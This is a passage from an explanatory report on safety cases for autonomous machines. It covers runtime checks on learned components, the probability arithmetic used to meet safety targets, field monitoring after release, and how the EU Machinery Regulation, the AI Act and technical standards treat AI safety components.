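This keeps the principle of 2019, but it is hard to see how it can deliver all the promised speed. If the last layer stops the warehouse robot at two metres, the robot cannot pass a person at one metre, however intelligent the outer layers are. Engineers would have to relax the limit. If they relax it permanently, the last layer no longer covers the worst case. If they let the risk assessment relax it when the situation looks harmless, a wrong assessment can hurt someone, and any learned model used in the assessment needs strong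 evidence of its own. Relaxing a self-driving car's distance rules raises the same problem.

The outer layers can still help without changing the limit. A robot that anticipates a person's path can avoid many emergency stops by slowing down early or taking another aisle. Capability assessment is also less of a problem. Schneider and colleagues say engineers can develop the certificates with ordinary safety methods, since the logic is simple. But some of the inputs, such as an estimate of visibility, may come from learned software.

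In the 2019 blog post, Adler wrote that monitors work in a fully automated way, so that engineers understand them. The 2024 chapter requires this only of the last layer and allows AI in layers that would shape most of the machine's behaviour. This probably wasn't a change of mind, because the 2018 paper on dynamic risk assessment came before the post. The post was a short piece about terminology and seems to have simplified the matter.

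The researchers acknowledge that the approach is immature. Adler and Klaes left dynamic assurance out of their 2022 proposal because many of the solutions were "still in their infancy", although they had helped to start a workshop on the subject. Two years later, Schneider and colleagues wrote that work on dynamic risk management as a whole was "still just at the beginning".

### Counting runtime checks towards the target

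If a data-driven component stays in the safety-critical path, developers need to know how many of its errors will get past the checks. IESE's uncertainty wrapper is software placed around a learned model to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong, for instance because of fog. When the estimated likelihood of error is too high, the system can slow down, switch to a simpler algorithm or ask the driver to take over. The last option is doubtful because, as Schneider and colleagues note, a car often cannot look far enough ahead to give a distracted driver time to understand the situation.

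In a hypothetical example, a model errs on 1% of its inputs, and a runtime check catches 95% of the errors. Out of 10,000 inputs, the check catches 95 of the 100 errors and misses five, which is 0.05% of all inputs. If the check also flags 3% of the 9,900 correct outputs, it raises 297 false alarms, about three for every error it catches. This trade-off also arises in practice. Schneider and colleagues say that the estimated uncertainty is often so high that the system would react too frequently. Combining the estimates from successive images can help.

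Kläs and colleagues add such a check to their calculation for the component that recognises stop signs. As before, *p*<sub>test</sub> is the upper bound on the failure rate from testing, and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the probability of use outside the intended scope. The new term, *p*<sub>detect</sub>, is a lower bound on the share of dangerous failures that the check detects within the scope:

*p*<sub>unsafe</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>test</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub> − *p*<sub>detect</sub>) + *p*<sub>out</sub>

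Of the roughly 200 dangerous misses in the developers' test, the check detects 85, or 42.5%. With so few cases, the developers can be 99.99% confident only that the true rate is at least about 30%, so they use 0.30. The component can then have a test failure rate of up to 0.0021 and still meet the overall target of 0.002, because the check stops some failures from doing harm.

Strictly speaking, the developers should multiply (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub>) by (1 − *p*<sub>detect</sub>), since the check counts only while the car is within the scope. The published formula is too lenient by about three in ten million in this example, which hardly matters.

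A second kind of check detects that the car has left its scope. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of these cases occur because the car is outside Germany, and that a GPS check catches 99% of those. This removes 49.5% of the last term in the formula. The permitted failure rates in testing are then as follows:

| What the developers take into account | Perfect labels | One label in 1,000 wrong |
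|---|---|---|
| Testing and use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The same, with detection of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The same, with the GPS check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With realistic labels, the two checks triple the permitted failure rate. This increase could determine whether a component is usable, which is a good reason to include runtime checks in the calculation and not just mention them in the safety case.

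The GPS check is unusually simple. More advanced detectors compare new images with the test data and raise an alarm if they look too different. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms, but not what share of unfamiliar situations it catches, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but without counting their benefit in the numerical estimates. When the product is released, developers therefore still rely largely on expert estimates for unforeseen situations.

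### Checking the safety case after release

Field data can show whether those estimates were right. Adler and Klaes propose attaching safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims and assumptions in a safety case. An SPI is a measurement taken during operation that shows whether a claim or assumption still holds. The idea comes from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, and Adler and Klaes see no reason not to use SPIs for many kinds of machinery.

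In the stop sign example, an obvious candidate is the probability of use outside the scope, which the developers put at 0.0005. If data from the cars showed that it was 0.001, the permitted test failure rate with failure detection would drop from 0.0021 to about 0.0014. An unchanged component that had passed its tests with a failure rate of 0.0018 would then no longer meet the target.

SPIs can also reveal situations nobody thought of. Suppose the safety case for a robot in an open work yard claims it always keeps at least a metre away from moving objects. A near miss with a cyclist would violate that claim, even if the developers had never considered bicycles. The engineers would learn that their argument had a gap and could look for it.

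However, someone or something has to detect the near miss. A car that fails to detect a stop sign doesn't detect its own failure either, so the developers need an independent source, such as a map or a recording that people review later. An indicator based on the same camera may well miss the same signs. The first warning may be an accident, so it matters how many machines are in use by then.

Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, suggest linking the number of machines in operation to the strength of the safety case. Developers would look for gaps in the knowledge behind their safety reasoning, such as how often a dangerous situation occurs, and collect field data to fill them. A manufacturer might begin with a few demonstrators under human supervision, as robotaxi companies have done. If the data confirm the assumptions, the stronger argument could justify more machines with less supervision.

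This is sensible, but the early stages provide little evidence about rare failures. As a rule of thumb, it takes 30,000 independent demands without a failure to have 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, the most lenient limit for SIL 4. The strictest SIL 4 limit takes ten times as many. Human supervision complicates the count, because when a supervisor brakes, nobody can be sure what the machine would have done. Wolny and colleagues cite several methods for building confidence step by step, but say it is still unclear how far these can be combined for autonomous machines.

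A small fleet will also rarely meet the most unusual situations. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL*, LOPAAS's other Fraunhofer partner is working on a system to handle these situations in cars and trains. The system continuously assesses whether it can operate safely, and slows down or avoids obstacles when it is uncertain.

Software updates add a difficulty because data from thousands of hours of operation describe the version that was running at the time, and a retrained model may behave differently. The newest work from Adler's institute addresses a related problem. Its Mod2SDV project combines automated safety engineering with virtual testing so that carmakers can develop updates faster, according to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). To introduce a system in steps, engineers would also need a way to decide how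 much of the old field evidence still applies after each update.

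## How does he think autonomous machines should be regulated?

Anyone who wants to sell a machine in the European Union must first show that it meets EU law. The law sets essential health and safety requirements, and the European standards organisations supply most of the technical details in harmonised standards, as EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains in *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Manufacturers don't have to use these standards, but if they do, the authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standards cover. Manufacturers who don't use them must show in some other way that the machine meets those requirements.

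*Which laws, standards, and research initiatives exist* (Adler and Feth, 2020) describes the same division in German product safety law. The law only requires developers to follow the state of the art, and standards are supposed to describe it. Traditionally, industry representatives did this in retrospect, by agreeing on a minimum level. For AI in safety-critical uses, experts increasingly write recommendations in advance, so they have less practical experience to draw on.

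Adler and Klaes complained in 2022 that neither level covered autonomous machines. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which applies until 19 January 2027, requires that a fault in the control software must not cause a hazardous situation. But the directive and its harmonised standards assume that people program this software in detail. Adler and Klaes argued that machines using AI for safety-relevant functions might therefore not reach the European market, even if they would make work safer and more efficient. The obstacle they describe is a lack of standards rather than a ban, and they do not name a machine that it has kept out. Their claim is still plausible, because a manufacturer with no standard to follow has to convince others with its own argument that the machine is safe.

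### What the law should fix

In their 2022 article for KAN, Adler and Kläs propose that legal requirements focus on the claims essential for safety, which are usually at the top of a safety case. Requirements further down may not be part of a valid safety argument for every machine, so prescribing them by law may restrict designers or cause unnecessary expense.

A law requiring high-quality training data for every learned component would make sense for a robot that relies on a learned model to avoid people. But if a conventional laser scanner stops the robot in front of any obstacle, its safety hardly depends on how well the route-planning software has learned, so the manufacturer would pay for better data without making anyone much safer.

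Adler and Klaes also think that a law requiring only "a safety case" might be too generic. They suggest that regulators specify the first reasoning steps and make the resulting claims legal requirements. In their electrical example, the law might require manufacturers to control the electrical hazard without prescribing the insulation. They don't say how many steps the law should specify, and much of the disagreement would probably be about that.

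Adler and Klaes apply this to the draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems into three risk classes with measures for each. The draft was based on the assumption that these measures work and that the same effort would not reduce risk more elsewhere. They cite other researchers who doubted this and proposed more risk levels and a model that traces general values down to things an assessor can observe.

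### Definitions, test sites and research cultures

The article for KAN also calls for consistent definitions of "AI system" and "autonomous system" in laws and standards, because without them nobody can tell where the gaps are. The EU has not achieved this. The AI Act regulates "AI systems", while the new Machinery Regulation avoids the term and refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, read this phrase as covering only systems that continue to learn after sale. It also excludes any AI that doesn't use machine learning.

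Adler and Klaes summarise further recommendations from the ExamAI project. One was to create experimental spaces where companies and authorities could try out safety cases, since a safety case only organises evidence that has to be generated elsewhere. Carmakers already had test areas and pilot projects with shuttle buses, but manufacturing had few. Because this work is expensive, Adler and Klaes also wanted financial support for participants who would not profit directly.

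EU law now provides for something similar. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires member states to have AI "regulatory sandboxes" running by 2 August 2027. These are supervised environments for developing and testing new systems. For high-risk AI in machinery, however, the sandbox rules apply only once the EU has written the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, which may take until August 2028.

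Another recommendation was to support work on standards. Reaching consensus takes time that large organisations can spare more easily than small ones, and universities with valuable expertise may see little benefit in taking part. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to make standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The small-business association SMEunited warned in a sponsored article, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal risks reducing small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

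Finally, ExamAI called for a cultural change. Safety researchers and AI researchers have traditionally worked in isolation from each other. Adler and Klaes want safety engineers to move from checklists to arguments, and AI researchers to work more rigorously and document this in a safety case. They think safety cases suit both groups, because a safety case requires explanations but can also use the statistical evidence familiar to data scientists.

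### What he recommends for farm machinery

Farm machines raise the same problems outdoors, often without a fence. The main recommendation Adler presents in *Nachhaltige Landwirtschaft durch KI und autonome Systeme* ("Sustainable agriculture through AI and autonomous systems") is to research new safety concepts and then write them into regulations or standards. It comes from a position paper published by Germany's agriculture ministry.

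Fraunhofer IESE's white paper *Making agriculture sustainable with AI and autonomous systems*, which lists Adler as its contact, explains why new concepts are needed. While a driver watches the field, engineers mainly have to make sure that functions such as the brakes work. Without a driver, they can try to exclude the hazard, for example with a fence and a gate that stops every machine when opened. Such simple measures are often impractical for economic or ecological reasons, and the machine must then recognise hazards itself, including a person standing among tall plants.

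A drone could fly ahead and report what it sees to another machine. The white paper suggests that the machines exchange machine-readable safety cases, so that the receiver can judge the drone's report. Regulations that consider each machine separately can miss hazards that arise between machines. In his slides, Adler asks where to draw the system's boundary. He points to VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule for autonomous systems, which extends the boundary to the whole working system, including the people in it.

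Definitions are also a problem. A draft of ISO 18497, the standard for partially automated and autonomous farm machinery, defined "automated" as a "technique, process, or system". The white paper objects that "automated" is a property, and asks whether a machine does anything that is not automated.

### A person detector under two laws

Wolny and colleagues show how much can depend on standards, using the example of an AI safety component that detects people in a machine's surroundings. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), places certain products in one of two lists, Part A and Part B. Part A includes safety components that continue to learn in use, and its products must always involve a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation. Part B includes other protective devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may assess them without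 a notified body, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

Under the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires a third-party assessment. Wolny and colleagues combine the two laws as follows:

| Detector | Harmonised standards covering all requirements | Third-party assessment | High-risk under the AI Act |
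|---|---|---|---|
| Continues to learn in use | make no difference | yes | yes |
| Stops learning before sale | missing or not used | yes | yes |
| Stops learning before sale | used | not required | no |

The same detector in the same workplace could therefore be high-risk one year and not the next, because a committee had finished a standard. There is some logic to this, since an outside check is less necessary if experts have agreed how to build something safely. But a worker faces the same danger if the detector misses them. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. For now, the detector would probably be high-risk either way.

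This reading of the AI Act is open to challenge. For products other than machinery, such as those still listed in the annex section that used to include it, the amended Act states that a high-risk classification does not affect a manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards instead of a third party. That suggests a system can be high-risk even if its manufacturer is allowed to assess it alone. The conditions for classifying AI in machines were also a key issue in the EU's expert group on machinery, according to IBF Solutions, which sells product compliance software.

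The Omnibus of July 2026 keeps the AI Act's test for high-risk systems but removes most of the Act's direct duties for those in machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this change as presented at short notice and long contentious. Whether the detector is high-risk may still depend on a standard, but most of the manufacturer's resulting duties will be in one law.

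The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, with no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the German accident insurers' association DGUV. For up to a year and a half after that, the detector will have to meet the general machinery requirements but not the special ones for high-risk AI. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the special requirements. IBF Solutions reports that the first of these, EN 18286, received its official reference on 14 October 2026. It covers a company's quality management, so it won't specify how reliably the detector must find people.

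### Do the requirements add up to safety?

Wolny and colleagues' more basic objection is that neither law contains a structured argument for why meeting its requirements makes a product safe. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but nothing in the Act or its explanatory recitals justifies assuming that this list is complete. The Commission's requests to the standards organisations also do not specify how detailed the standards must be.

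Each harmonised standard must have an annex that matches its sections to the legal requirements. Wolny and colleagues find that this annex does not clearly show which technical measures fulfil each general requirement, and they suggest using a safety case to do so. Two of the four authors work at BAuA, Germany's workplace safety institute, and one at the Federal Network Agency, so the criticism does not come only from researchers who want more freedom for developers.

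The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable risks, and the AI Act requires them to judge the remaining overall risk acceptable. This last requirement is close to the top-level claim Adler and Klaes want the law to contain. The objection applies better to the other items on the list, such as data quality, because the Act does not explain how they contribute to that claim or how much of each is enough. The Omnibus may not solve this, since the Commission has to reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP notes that much depends on how far the Commission adapts them to machines.

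### Which standards use safety cases

Standards could supply the missing argument, but those on AI and autonomous systems differ in whether they use safety cases:

| Document | Field | Role of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | autonomous products, especially road vehicles | central; the case must be reasonably complete and well formed |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | autonomous systems in all sectors | core concept, also covering other aspects of trustworthiness |
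| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | core concept or key deliverable |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in all sectors | not considered |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | successor to TR 5469 | not considered in the drafts, according to Wolny and colleagues |

The last two come from the group that maintains IEC 61508. Adler and Klaes noticed in 2022 that TR 5469 was moving towards a rule-based approach. Adler's farm machinery slides show the expected scheme, a grid that sorts AI by type and how a system uses it. For the simplest class of AI, developers apply the risk reduction methods of existing functional safety standards. The German VDE rule departs further from tradition by adding "uncertainty-related" failures for AI to the existing categories of random hardware failures and systematic failures. It also discusses giving these new failures their own failure rate once engineers know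 more about the technology.

TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report that describes methods, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). TS 22440 is meant to go further and set requirements. The German standards institute DIN lists the first part, on its page *Artificial intelligence*, as a project for use alongside the functional safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Even once finished, TS 22440 would not give manufacturers a legal presumption of conformity in Europe unless it led to a harmonised standard.

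Three documents built around safety cases are not independent evidence of broad support for Adler's view, because his institute, Fraunhofer IESE, had links to all three. Adler and Feth report that the institute sat on the review committee for UL 4600 and worked in the group that wrote the VDE rule. LOPAAS, which Adler managed, contributed to ISO/PAS 8800. But others supported the idea too, since ISO/PAS 8800 also reflects results from KI Absicherung, a project with major German car companies.

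### The case for detailed rules

With detailed rules, a manufacturer can see what it must do before it spends money on a design. Companies with similar machines can also expect similar treatment, whereas auditors may disagree about the same safety case. Small firms benefit most, because they can follow a list without hiring people who understand both safety engineering and data science. Under the Machinery Regulation, a sufficiently complete set of harmonised standards can also save them the cost of a notified body.

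Adler and Klaes accept part of this, including that a checklist can be faster and cheaper. They would leave the detail to standards, which manufacturers can depart from if they have a better solution. For small organisations, they offer support for standards work and guidance on writing safety cases. This is a reasonable answer on flexibility but a weaker one on predictability. A small firm could write a careful safety case and still be unable to sell its machine because, as Wolny and colleagues admit, following the guidance in the newer standards can hardly guarantee that a notified body will accept the resulting argument.

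The AI Act also shows that laws that set only goals work poorly when the standards that supply the details aren't ready. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Writing the details into the law would not have solved this, because legislators would have needed technical knowledge that the standards committees were still trying to agree on. In the article for KAN, Adler and Kläs recommend safety cases for technologies that engineers have too little experience using in safety-critical applications, which leaves room for detailed rules where they have enough. UL 4600 already allows such a combination, since a manufacturer can use compliance with ISO 26262 as part of its safety case.
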